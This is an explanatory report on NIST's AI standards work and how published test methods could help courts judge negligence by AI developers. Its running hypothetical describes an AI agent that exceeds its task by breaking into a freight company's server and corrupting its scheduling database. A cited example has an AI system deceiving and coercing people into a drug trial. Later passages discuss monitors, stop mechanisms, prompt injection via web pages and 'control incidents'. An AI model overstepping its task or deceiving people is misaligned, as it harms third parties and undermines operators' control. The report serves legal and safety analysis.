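# NIST's role in AI safety standards and dangerous-capability evaluation, and how it could complement private liability

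## What is NIST, and how does liability for AI harm work?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is the US government's measurement laboratory and part of the Department of Commerce. Its scientists maintain the reference measurements that American industry uses to check its instruments, and they develop ways to measure things that industry cannot yet measure reliably, including AI systems. A small centre within NIST, announced in 2023, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

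Under private liability, a person or company that suffers harm can sue whoever caused it, and a court can order the defendant to pay. No agency has to bring or approve the suit. A court deciding whether an AI developer was careless needs some idea of what a careful developer would have done, and NIST is one of the few public bodies that publish technical work on that question.

### A laboratory without enforcement powers

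In the U.S. Code section *Establishment, functions, and activities*, Congress established NIST as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". It cannot fine an AI developer or stop a release. An earlier version of NIST's web page *Artificial intelligence* described the agency's mission as "nonregulatory", and the agency relied on companies to adopt its work voluntarily. NIST also has little authority over the rest of government. A 1995 law assigned it to coordinate federal work on technical standards with the private sector's, but it has no control over other agencies' work on standards, according to the online guide *U.S. Standards System*.

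The main legal basis for NIST's AI work is section 278h-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, enacted in January 2021. It requires NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and take part in developing them. It also allows NIST to support research on safety and robustness, benchmarks, and auditing methods. A 2022 amendment allows NIST to set up testbeds, which are controlled environments for studying how systems fail or can be attacked.

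In its best-known order, Congress gave NIST two years to work with companies and other agencies on "a voluntary risk management framework". The framework had to offer common definitions for properties such as safety and interpretability, along with methods for judging systems and reducing their risks. It could not require anyone to use specific products or services. NIST published the resulting AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

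The section does not let NIST demand a developer's documents or require access to a model before release. NIST staff test unreleased models only with the developer's agreement, which the developer may legally decline to give. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) described agreements under which developers give the centre privileged access before and after release and waive their terms of service so that testers may try to break a model's protections.

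### Guidance, consensus standards and regulation

People in AI policy use the word "standard" for different kinds of document, and the differences matter in a lawsuit. NIST's own staff write its guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, and usually publish a draft for comment before finishing it. NIST can revise the framework at any time, and a new administration can ask it to. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

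Private standards bodies produce consensus standards through committees of companies, researchers and other interested parties, who negotiate a text until they broadly agree. One such body, the International Organization for Standardization, produced ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. NIST staff sit on such committees and can help advance a text, but they do not control it. In a pilot project, they now write early "zero drafts" of AI standards, ask the public for comments and plan to give the results to standards bodies to finish. NIST's *Super intelligence*, the current version of its AI page, calls the international standards it supports "voluntary and market-driven".

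Regulation differs from both because a legislature gives an agency the power to make binding rules and punish those who break them. The Federal Aviation Administration has this power over airlines, but NIST has no such power over AI.

A voluntary standard can gain legal force when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a statute. State legislatures have begun to refer to NIST's framework and ISO 42001, a trend that Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes as incorporating non-binding technical standards into legal requirements. NIST gains no enforcement power in either case.

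### The AI centre and its three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. The EA Crux Project, an unofficial reference wiki, describes it as a central hub for AI safety research, evaluation and standard-setting, created amid growing worry about catastrophic risks. The institute drafted guidelines, worked with its British counterpart to test a model before its release, and hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar institutes in San Francisco.

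According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", and the mission shifted towards national security and commercial competition. By March 2026 NIST listed the centre's focus areas as the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, the secure deployment of US systems and their protection from adversaries. Section 278h-1 does not mention the centre, so Lutnick could make these changes without an amendment to that section. A later secretary could redirect the centre just as easily unless Congress writes its duties into law.

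In autumn 2026 the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This time only the wording seems to have changed. NIST's old page, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, and its new one, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, both open by describing the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. The centre is to help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. These evaluations will concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models and represents the United States abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American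 technology.

This mission is more useful for some private liability claims than for others. If an AI agent breaks into a business's network, the business may find published methods from the centre that bear on its case. The parents of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm will find much less, because that harm is not among the risks NIST names. Another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, studies the trustworthiness of AI systems more broadly.

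The centre is small, and its leadership has been unsettled. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, the statement accompanying the bill directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million to expanding NIST's AI work through the centre. Section 278h-1 had authorised more for this work, $93.7 million for 2025, the last year on its schedule, but Congress does not have to fund what it authorises. In budget slides from June 2026, NIST counted $11.0 million for the centre and planned to raise this to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, but the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million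 to $729.2 million.

### Why federal documents now say "super intelligence"

President Donald Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he told an audience that the technology was "pure genius". He announced the replacement term, "super intelligence", at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The order directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits, according to the policy passage quoted in full by Hendrix (2026) in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's followers on Truth Social, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

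The order applies "superintelligence" (SI) to everything federal law already defines as AI, whereas AI researchers normally reserve the word for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human. A spam filter that counted as AI in August 2026 therefore counts as SI now. Agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose wording for a statutory definition, but until Congress acts, the term in the statutes, including section 278h-1, remains "artificial intelligence". In *AI by any other name?*, the privacy lawyer Dickey expects the practical problems to come from using two terms at once. A company may have agreed in a contract to follow federal guidance on "AI" and then find that the newest guidance doesn't contain the word.

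### Negligence, and a break-in at a freight company

Tort law deals with harms that people do to one another outside any contract. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have made most of it case by case, although legislatures can change it. Each state therefore has its own version, and a developer could win in one state and lose in another on the same facts.

In a hypothetical liability case, a developer sells access to an AI agent, a model that pursues a goal by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A consulting firm asks the agent to find out what a freight company charges its biggest customers. Those prices are not public. The agent finds a flaw in one of the freight company's servers, breaks in and copies the price files. In the process, it corrupts the database that schedules the trucks. The trucks stand idle for nine days, costing the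 freight company $4 million. The consultants never asked for a break-in. The freight company sues the developer, although it has no contract with it.

A plaintiff's most likely claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is probably the easiest of them to establish here. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not a contract links them. The developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking into a server to get a price list. That argument becomes hard to believe if the developer's own tests before release had shown the model finding and exploiting flaws in servers. Such a test is called a dangerous-capability evaluation,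 which measures whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm.

Breach is harder to prove. The freight company must show that the developer's precautions fell short of the standard of care, the level of precaution that the court requires. This depends on whether the developer tested the agent for this ability, whether it tested hard enough to find it, and whether it should have added safeguards after seeing the results, such as a monitor that halts the agent when it starts probing a stranger's server. Judges and juries look to earlier cases, expert witnesses, and industry standards and customs, but these sources offer little guidance on AI agents. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models. Each side can hire a respectable expert, and the two may disagree about what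 counts as a competent test.

Causation has a factual part and a legal part. For the factual part, the freight company must first show that the intruder was an AI agent and whose agent it was. Its own server logs may contain only connections from a rented computer, while the developer and the consultants hold the more revealing records. The company must then show that reasonable care would have prevented the loss. If the missing precaution was a monitor, someone has to show that it would have caught this agent on this task, perhaps by running the task again with the monitor switched on. Agents do not behave identically on every run, so the result may well be a measure of how often the monitor catches the agent, from which the jury must still decide whether it would have prevented this loss.

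The legal part is whether the link between carelessness and harm is close enough to justify liability. If the consultants had asked for the break-in, the developer would argue that their crime was an "intervening cause". Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts now tend to let a defendant off if it could not have foreseen the misuse. They think that public warnings from AI companies and researchers make at least some misuse foreseeable, but they also note that courts in different states have treated gun manufacturers quite differently after shootings. Another question in the consultants' case would be whether they could have broken in without the model's help. Evaluators call the difference that an AI system makes to what people can achieve "uplift", and measuring it requires separate experiments.

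Finally, the freight company must prove damage. Nine days without trucks is a real loss, but negligence law protects people and property far more readily than profits, and many states don't allow compensation for purely financial loss. Recovering the $4 million may therefore depend on whether a corrupted database counts as damaged property. The developer will also point to the flaw in the server. If the freight company neglected to repair it, most states would reduce the award to reflect the company's share of the fault.

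### Design defect and strict liability

The freight company could also argue that the agent is a product with a design defect, meaning a flaw shared by every copy that makes it unreasonably dangerous. In many states the plaintiff proves this by pointing to a reasonable alternative design, a feasible design that would have reduced the harm without unacceptable drawbacks. That might be the same agent with a control that stops it from entering any system unless the user has shown a right to be there. The parties would then argue about measurements of how many break-ins the control prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks. But the court must first accept that an AI model is a "product". Van der Merwe and colleagues reported that, as of 2024, courts had seldom ruled on whether software is a product, and had mostly said it isn't unless it came inside a physical object.

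Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They could conceivably add the development of very powerful AI models, but they are reluctant to lengthen the list, and they typically decline to apply this form of liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. It is unclear how that last limit would apply to a model that customers use over the internet but that stays on the developer's own servers. Product liability is sometimes also called "strict", but in practice it combines strict rules with rules much like negligence, in a mix that varies by state. Even under a truly strict rule, the freight company would have to prove that the developer's agent caused its loss, so it would need some technical evidence, though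 less than under negligence.

NIST can supply measures and methods for answering the technical questions in such a case. Courts can supply the consequences.

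## Why would private liability need a standards body?

To find a developer negligent, a court has to decide which precautions were worth their cost. The best-known formula for this comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York harbour shortly after two men from a tug had readjusted their ropes. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the man in charge of it had gone ashore the evening before. It sank with its cargo of flour.

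In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner shared the blame after the barge broke away. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the vessel will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

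Hand put no figures into his formula, and he warned that there was "no general rule" about unattended barges. He reasoned from the short January days and the haste of a wartime harbour, and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He could manage without figures partly because he had 13 earlier decisions about absent crew to compare, the oldest from 1843. A court judging the maker of an AI agent has hardly any comparable decisions to draw on.

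### A $2 million safeguard

Suppose a developer could buy, for $2 million a year, a monitor like the one that might have stopped the break-in at the freight company. The monitor would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.4%. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P here is the reduction in probability, 0.6 percentage points. Multiplying that by $500 million gives $3 million a year in expected harm averted. The monitor costs less than that, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

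Now suppose the experts disagree. The developer's witness thinks the monitor would cut the yearly chance by only 0.1 percentage points, which makes it worth $500,000 a year. The plaintiff's witness thinks the cut would be a full percentage point, which makes it worth $5 million a year. The monitor pays for itself if the cut is at least 0.4 points, which is well within the range between the two estimates. Even if both experts are honest, the jury may have no better basis for its verdict than which one it found more convincing.

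A published measurement could narrow the range. NIST might publish a set of tasks designed to induce an agent to break into servers, and a procedure for counting the break-ins a monitor stops. Suppose laboratories following the procedure find that this monitor stops between 50% and 70% of them. If the yearly chance without it is 1%, the benefit is between $2.5 million and $3.5 million. Even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so the witnesses' disagreement about the exact number would not affect the verdict. The developer could also have made the same calculation before releasing the agent. Most tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and a narrower range should also bring the two sides' offers closer.

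But this test measures only how well the monitor works. If the yearly chance of the loss without the monitor was 0.5%, a monitor that stops 60% of break-ins averts only $1.5 million of expected harm a year, and leaving it out is not negligent. A laboratory can't find that 0.5% by testing the monitor, because it depends on how many customers use the agent, what they ask it to do and how often it has already misbehaved. The developer holds most of the records on these.

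NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework would not settle the dispute over the monitor. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that the framework may carry weight in a negligence case even though it is voluntary. But it contains little that a jury could apply to a particular safeguard. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) criticises it as a list of broad principles that leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". NIST acknowledges in the framework a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". A document useful in the monitor case would be much narrower and more technical.

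### How an uncertain standard changes behaviour

A vague legal standard will lead some developers to take extra care and others to take too little. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) explains why, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) returns to the subject.

A careless firm may escape liability if the court is lenient, which gives it a reason to spend less on safety. But each extra precaution lowers the chance that a court will find the firm negligent, and a finding of negligence can make it pay for the whole accident, including harm that a careful firm might also have caused. A firm may therefore buy precautions that help it in court but do little for safety.

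The monitor example can show both effects. Suppose the developer could spend a third million on extra safeguards, which would lower the yearly chance of the loss from 0.4% to 0.3%. That million would avert only $500,000 of expected harm, so society is best served if the developer stops at $2 million. The bracketed percentages in the table are invented chances that a court would hold the developer liable after an accident.

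| Yearly spending | Expected harm | Spending plus harm | Developer's expected cost, demanding courts | Developer's expected cost, breach hard to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | $5 million | $4.75 million (95%) | $1.75 million (35%) |
| $2 million | $2 million | $4 million | $3.2 million (60%) | $2.4 million (20%) |
| $3 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | $3.08 million (5%) | $3.15 million (10%) |

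If courts are demanding, the developer's cheapest choice is to spend $3 million, which is too much. If plaintiffs find breach hard to prove, its cheapest choice is to spend nothing. If everyone knew that courts required only the $2 million monitor, the developer would buy just that, because it would then owe no damages.

In Calfee and Craswell's notation, x is the level of risk that a firm chooses, L(x) is the expected harm at that level, and F(x) is the probability that a court will find x too high. L′ and F′ are the rates at which these rise as the firm takes more risk. At the best level for society, x*, two quantities pull against each other:

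- (1 − F(x*)) × L′(x*) is the share of any additional harm that the firm expects not to pay for.
- F′(x*) × L(x*) is the additional liability that the firm expects because more risk makes a finding against it more likely.

The firm takes too little care if the unpaid harm is larger than the additional liability, and too much if it is smaller. The two are equal only by coincidence.

Calfee and Craswell showed that the distortion can remain even if courts err equally often in both directions. In their model, too little care is most likely when the best precautions would nearly eliminate the risk of an accident, which may well be true of precautions against AI catastrophes. If courts make a negligent firm pay only for the harm beyond what a careful firm would have caused, uncertainty leads only to too little care.

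Companies have their own reasons to want clear standards. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov find it unsurprising that large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules in return for clear ones. A developer might therefore support a demanding NIST test. It might equally support an undemanding one, and a clear standard that requires too little would let developers be careless without risking liability.

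### Shavell's case for using both liability and regulation

The classic economic comparison of courts and regulators helps show what a standards body, which is neither, could add. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) names four considerations. The first is who knows more about the risk. A man felling a tree in his garden knows more than any agency about the danger to his neighbour's garage, but an agency may know more about a carcinogen than the firm using it. The second and third are that liability works badly if the firm can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit, for instance because nobody can trace a cancer to its source. The last is administrative cost, since courts act only after someone has suffered harm, while a regulator must check firms that may never harm anyone.

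Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) compares the two in a mathematical model with a numerical example. Many firms could each cause an accident, with harm ranging from $10,000 to $100,000. Each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the spread across firms. If the regulator acts alone, the best it can do is make every firm spend $86.12 on care, the right amount for a firm in the middle. The less dangerous firms then spend too much and the more dangerous ones too little.

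If the firms have $80,000 each and a 90% chance of being sued after an accident, liability alone does better than this, and combining it with regulation does better still. The regulator can lower the compulsory minimum to $70, which affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and the threat of a lawsuit makes the rest spend more. But if the firms have only $60,000 each and victims sue half the time, the threat is too weak to make any firm spend more than the minimum. Liability then adds nothing, and the regulator should return the minimum to $86.12.

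Unlike Shavell's regulator, NIST can't compel firms to take care, but it can supply knowledge. One version of Shavell's model suggests how much this could matter. In that version, the regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't, and firms that underestimate the danger take too little care even when they expect to pay for accidents. Shavell assumed that the regulator doesn't share its knowledge, because technical information about risk is sometimes too complex to pass on. But passing on such information is much of what a standards body does. If NIST could show developers how readily a certain kind of agent breaks into servers, the threat of lawsuits would give them a reason to act on that information, even without a compulsory minimum level of care.

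This works best if NIST publishes a measurement method rather than a required score. A rule that every monitor must stop 60% of break-ins would have the same weakness as the $86.12 minimum, because it would be too strict for a developer whose agent only sorts email and too lax for one whose agent runs a power company's network. Each developer can instead combine its measured result with what it knows about its own costs and customers, and a court can later do the same.

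A shared method should also make lawsuits cheaper, because the parties would not have to pay experts to devise a new test for each case. No single litigant has much reason to develop a shared method, because that litigant would pay for it and everyone else could use it for free. Weil (2024), a strong supporter of liability, accepts the general point in *The limits of liability* that liability alone is not an effective tool for solving public good problems.

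### When the loss is larger than the firm

Suppose a developer worth $2 billion sells a model that could cause a $10 billion loss. If the loss occurs, the victims can recover at most 20% of it. This limit also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the loss. If a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the loss from 0.2% to 0.1%, it averts an expected $10 million of harm a year, so omitting it is plainly negligent under Hand's formula. But the developer can lose no more than $2 billion, so its expected loss without the safeguard is only $4 million a year. It therefore saves $1 million a year by being negligent, even if nobody disputes the standard and every victim sues.

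A clear standard does help if the safeguard is cheaper. Under a negligence rule, the developer would buy a safeguard that costs $3 million a year, because it would then avoid an expected $4 million in damages. Under strict liability, it would owe damages with or without the safeguard, so buying it would only cut the expected bill from $4 million to $2 million, which is not worth $3 million. A published standard can therefore help a negligence rule get a nearly insolvent firm to buy some safeguards it would otherwise skip. It can't do so for the $5 million safeguard, because the developer doesn't have enough money to pay the damages that would make buying it worthwhile.

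The largest AI companies could probably pay $10 billion, but larger catastrophes could exceed what even they can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that binding safety rules should supplement liability for such harms. Compulsory insurance is another remedy. An insurer that had to cover the whole $10 billion would take the full loss into account, and could charge less to a developer with the safeguard.

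The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a scheme of this kind for American nuclear power. It requires operators to carry insurance but caps their liability at the most that insurers will cover. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap secures quick compensation but does not limit the harm an accident could do. Insurers of AI developers would also need to tell good safeguards from bad ones before setting premiums, so published measurements might be as useful to insurers as to courts.

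### Would strict liability make standards unnecessary?

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes making developers strictly liable, which would avoid much of the argument about reasonable care. A developer would decide for itself whether to buy the monitor, using everything it knows, and a court would not need to judge that decision. Weil argues that this works even while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, because nobody has to agree on the risk in advance.

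Weil also thinks that courts consider too little in negligence cases. *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask, similarly, whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

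Shavell (2024) similarly argues that, under a negligence rule, a firm might not replace an old crane if it knows that a plaintiff would struggle to show a clear need for a newer one. A standards body could weaken this argument for strict liability by publishing the evidence about cranes, or about monitors. It could do much less to weaken Shavell's other argument, that strict liability gives people a reason to do less of a dangerous activity as well as to do it more carefully.

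Critics doubt that strict liability would work so well for AI. Choi observes that it draws out a firm's superior knowledge only if the firm has such knowledge. If developers do not know how to prevent harm at a sensible cost, strict liability only penalises them for releasing the product, though people who think AI is not ready for release may want that. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), worries about lost benefits. A model that finds flaws in software helps many people who never pay its developer. If the developer must pay for every harm but collects only part of the benefit, it may withhold abilities that would do more good than harm. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for the harm.

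Under strict liability, a standards body would have less to do on breach but still plenty to do on causation and other issues. Under Senate Bill 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, a victim would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Published tests of how agents behave would be directly relevant to what a user could have foreseen.

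Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends even more on measurement. A company that causes a catastrophe may be bankrupt before anyone can collect, so Weil would charge it for the risk after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. Weil imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation.

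Courts would have to change their rules to allow this, because they normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to approve such high multiples. The 0.2% figure is also a problem. If one expert put the chance at 0.02% and another at 2%, the punitive damages would be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil calls the estimate a "formidable epistemic challenge" and has urged technical researchers to work on it, but points out that regulators must make similar guesses with less information. In an online discussion, Weil also conceded that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk, so the formula would have to account for how closely the two are connected. While a court using negligence needs to know whether the monitor was worth $2 million, a court using Weil's formula would need the probability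 of an event that has never happened, and NIST is a long way from being able to supply that.

### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence and make it easier for some plaintiffs to use. The proposed "malfunction doctrine" resembles one in product liability. It would let a plaintiff take the case to a jury with no other evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it was careful. Ramakrishnan would also extend the developer's duty of care to some purely financial and emotional harms, for which current law often allows no claim.

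The freight company would gain from both changes. Breaking into a server is a crime when a person does it, so the company could reach a jury without first paying an expert to explain what the developer should have done. It would also have a better chance of recovering its $4 million, even if a corrupted database doesn't count as damaged property. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs in such cases could usually find evidence of carelessness anyway, but the cost of finding it lowers their settlements and may keep some from suing.

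A plaintiff who reaches the jury can still lose, however. The developer would present its test results and safeguards, and the jury would have to decide whether they were good enough. A published method would then be as useful as it is under ordinary negligence law. The doctrine also does not help when nothing has malfunctioned. If a developer carelessly gives dangerous customers access to a model that works as designed, the plaintiff still has to show what the developer should have known about the model's abilities.

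Ramakrishnan points out that the threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from looking for dangers in their own models, because a plaintiff may later use what they find against them. No change in liability rules can fully solve this problem, and Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure that developers investigate. NIST lacks that power, but it could still reduce the advantage of not looking. If a published standard called for a particular test before release, a developer that had skipped the test would have to explain why to a jury.

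### Juries and old decisions

Some people doubt that juries should make these judgments. In a 2025 post, the AI governance group Fathom sympathises with the juror who must decide whether a company chose its tests and safeguards reasonably ten years earlier, in a "very messy and very nascent field". Jurors are not experts, and they judge the company's choices knowing what happened afterwards. By the time they reach a verdict, the technology may have changed so much that the verdict gives other companies little guidance. Fathom wants experts to write standards of care and keep them up to date, while still allowing injured people to sue.

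Choi suggests making the jury's question easier by asking whether the developer followed some recognised practice, rather than which practice was best. Courts already judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and accept a minority school of practice even if most practitioners disagree with it. The drawback is that a whole profession can be careless. A standards body would still be useful under this rule, since someone would have to record the recognised practices.

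A standards body could perhaps help most easily with the worry about hindsight. A test method published in 2026 shows a jury in 2036 what developers could have known and done then, and it was not written for the lawsuit. NIST would have to date every version and keep the old ones available after replacing them, so that a court does not judge a 2026 release by a 2030 test.

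## What could NIST publish about safer AI designs?

NIST could publish anything from general advice on managing risk to a count of the break-ins that a monitor stops, and its choice would affect which questions a court would still have to decide. The table compares five kinds of publication, using the ability to stop an AI agent quickly as the example. Its figures are invented.

| Kind of publication | What it might contain about stopping an agent | What the parties could still dispute |
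|---|---|---|
| Management process | Decide who may stop an agent, and review the decision every year | Whether the developer decided well |
| Catalogue of controls | Install a mechanism that can stop an agent | Whether the mechanism was fast and reliable enough |
| Test method | Give 299 stop orders at random moments and time each stop | What result a careful developer would have achieved |
| Performance threshold | Stop the agent within 30 seconds in at least 99% of cases | Whether 30 seconds was right for this product |
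| Reference design with measured cost and effect | Build the mechanism like this one, which stops an agent in 2 seconds and costs $1.5 million a year | Whether the developer's system was similar enough |

A test method can be useful on its own, as in the dispute over the $2 million monitor, but a threshold is of little use without one, because two laboratories could time the same agent differently.

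NIST already publishes reference designs for ordinary computer security. In 2025, working with 24 companies, it described 19 ways to build a "zero trust" network, which checks every request, even those from machines inside the organisation. Engineers built the examples from commercial products and showed that they worked, but did not measure how many break-ins each would prevent. NIST does not appear to have published comparable designs for AI agents. Its AI documents mostly describe management processes and list controls.

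### The AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, sets out a management process under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A developer that follows it makes someone responsible for each risk, describes how people will use the system and whom it could hurt, chooses ways to measure those harms, and decides which to reduce.

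Under one item in NIST's framework, the developer should have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. An automatic cut-off would satisfy this, but so might an on-call engineer who can shut the system down manually. NIST also states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which leaves each developer to decide how much danger is acceptable.

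The generative AI profile of July 2024 applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, from invented facts to help with chemical and biological weapons. It suggests more than 200 actions but adds no threshold that a system must meet to pass. For example, it suggests that organisations set criteria for deactivating a system, in line with their own risk tolerance, and review them regularly.

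NIST wrote the profile under a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the revocation did not withdraw the profile. NIST (2026) still listed the framework first among its AI work related to cybersecurity in slides for a January workshop. The profile and the framework were both written before agents that work for hours without supervision became common, so a court hearing the freight company's case would find them not closely matched to the facts.

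### Misuse risks, security controls and agent standards

NIST's AI centre went further in NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. The second draft, from January 2025, recommends that a developer predict what a planned model could help a criminal do and decide in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable. The developer should then protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and release the model only once the risk is under control. After release, the developer should watch for misuse and tell the public how it manages the risk.

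The centre published a first draft in July 2024. The second draft, released five days before Trump's inauguration, added more about testing and about chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It contains some of the material for a test method, but developers still set their own pass levels. NIST has since addressed test methods in separate evaluation guidance, and it does not appear to have finalised the draft. A plaintiff could show the draft to a jury as a sign of what specialists recommended in 2025, but the developer would reply that NIST never adopted it.

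NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies use to protect their computers. The *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* adapt this catalogue to AI. Each overlay selects the controls that matter in a particular setting and explains how to apply them. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five settings, including organisations that use a single AI agent, organisations that use several agents together, and AI developers.

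Controls are more specific than anything in the framework, but NIST often leaves the most important number blank. One control in the general catalogue requires the ability to disconnect remote access to a system within an "organization-defined time period". An organisation that sets this period at four hours has applied the control just as fully as one that sets it at four seconds. An overlay could specify the period for AI agents, and this may be the easiest way for NIST to move from listing controls towards setting thresholds.

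NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* is at an earlier stage. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, so it is closer to a management process than a test. In a preliminary draft, NIST asked reviewers whether the topics covered were enough to help an organisation set priorities, and how they expected the document to change their practices.

In February 2026 the AI centre also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It aims to support industry-led standards for agents, encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and study agent security and identity. So far the centre has used the initiative to ask developers for comments and participation, not for any particular precaution. In autumn 2026 NIST released a summary of the comments on one part of this work, concerning software and agentic AI. Standards for agent identity could eventually help the freight company prove causation,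 because its server logs might then show whose agent broke in, instead of only the address of a rented computer.

### What the October 2026 practices ask of organisations

The most specific federal document so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST's AI centre wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after several AI companies reported that agents under test had affected outside organisations. The voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents.

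The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" undermine the rules or safeguards its operator put in place to confine the task or keep humans in charge. The rules may be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

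The freight company break-in would probably count as a control incident, because the consultants asked only for prices and almost any business task implicitly forbids breaking into other companies' servers. If a monitor had stopped the agent while it was still probing the server, the event would probably have been a near-miss. But if the consultants had asked for the break-in, or if a hacker had planted instructions on a web page that the agent read, the agencies would treat the action as instructed and not primarily as a control incident. The consultants or the developer might still be liable in those cases, because a court has to consider more than the cause of the event.

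NSA (2026) defined control incidents more loosely when it announced the practices, describing them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under that wording, an agent that broke its operator's rules inside a sealed laboratory would not have caused an incident, though it would have under the document's own definition. NSA also urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, a much wider audience than the document names. In a lawsuit against the consultants, each side could quote official wording to support its case.

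The ten practices fall into five stages. An organisation prepares by putting technical controls in place and getting its staff ready. It detects trouble by monitoring agents for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work and are secure. It responds by collecting evidence and shutting the activity down. Before it lets agents resume, it verifies and strengthens their containment. It then reports by coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

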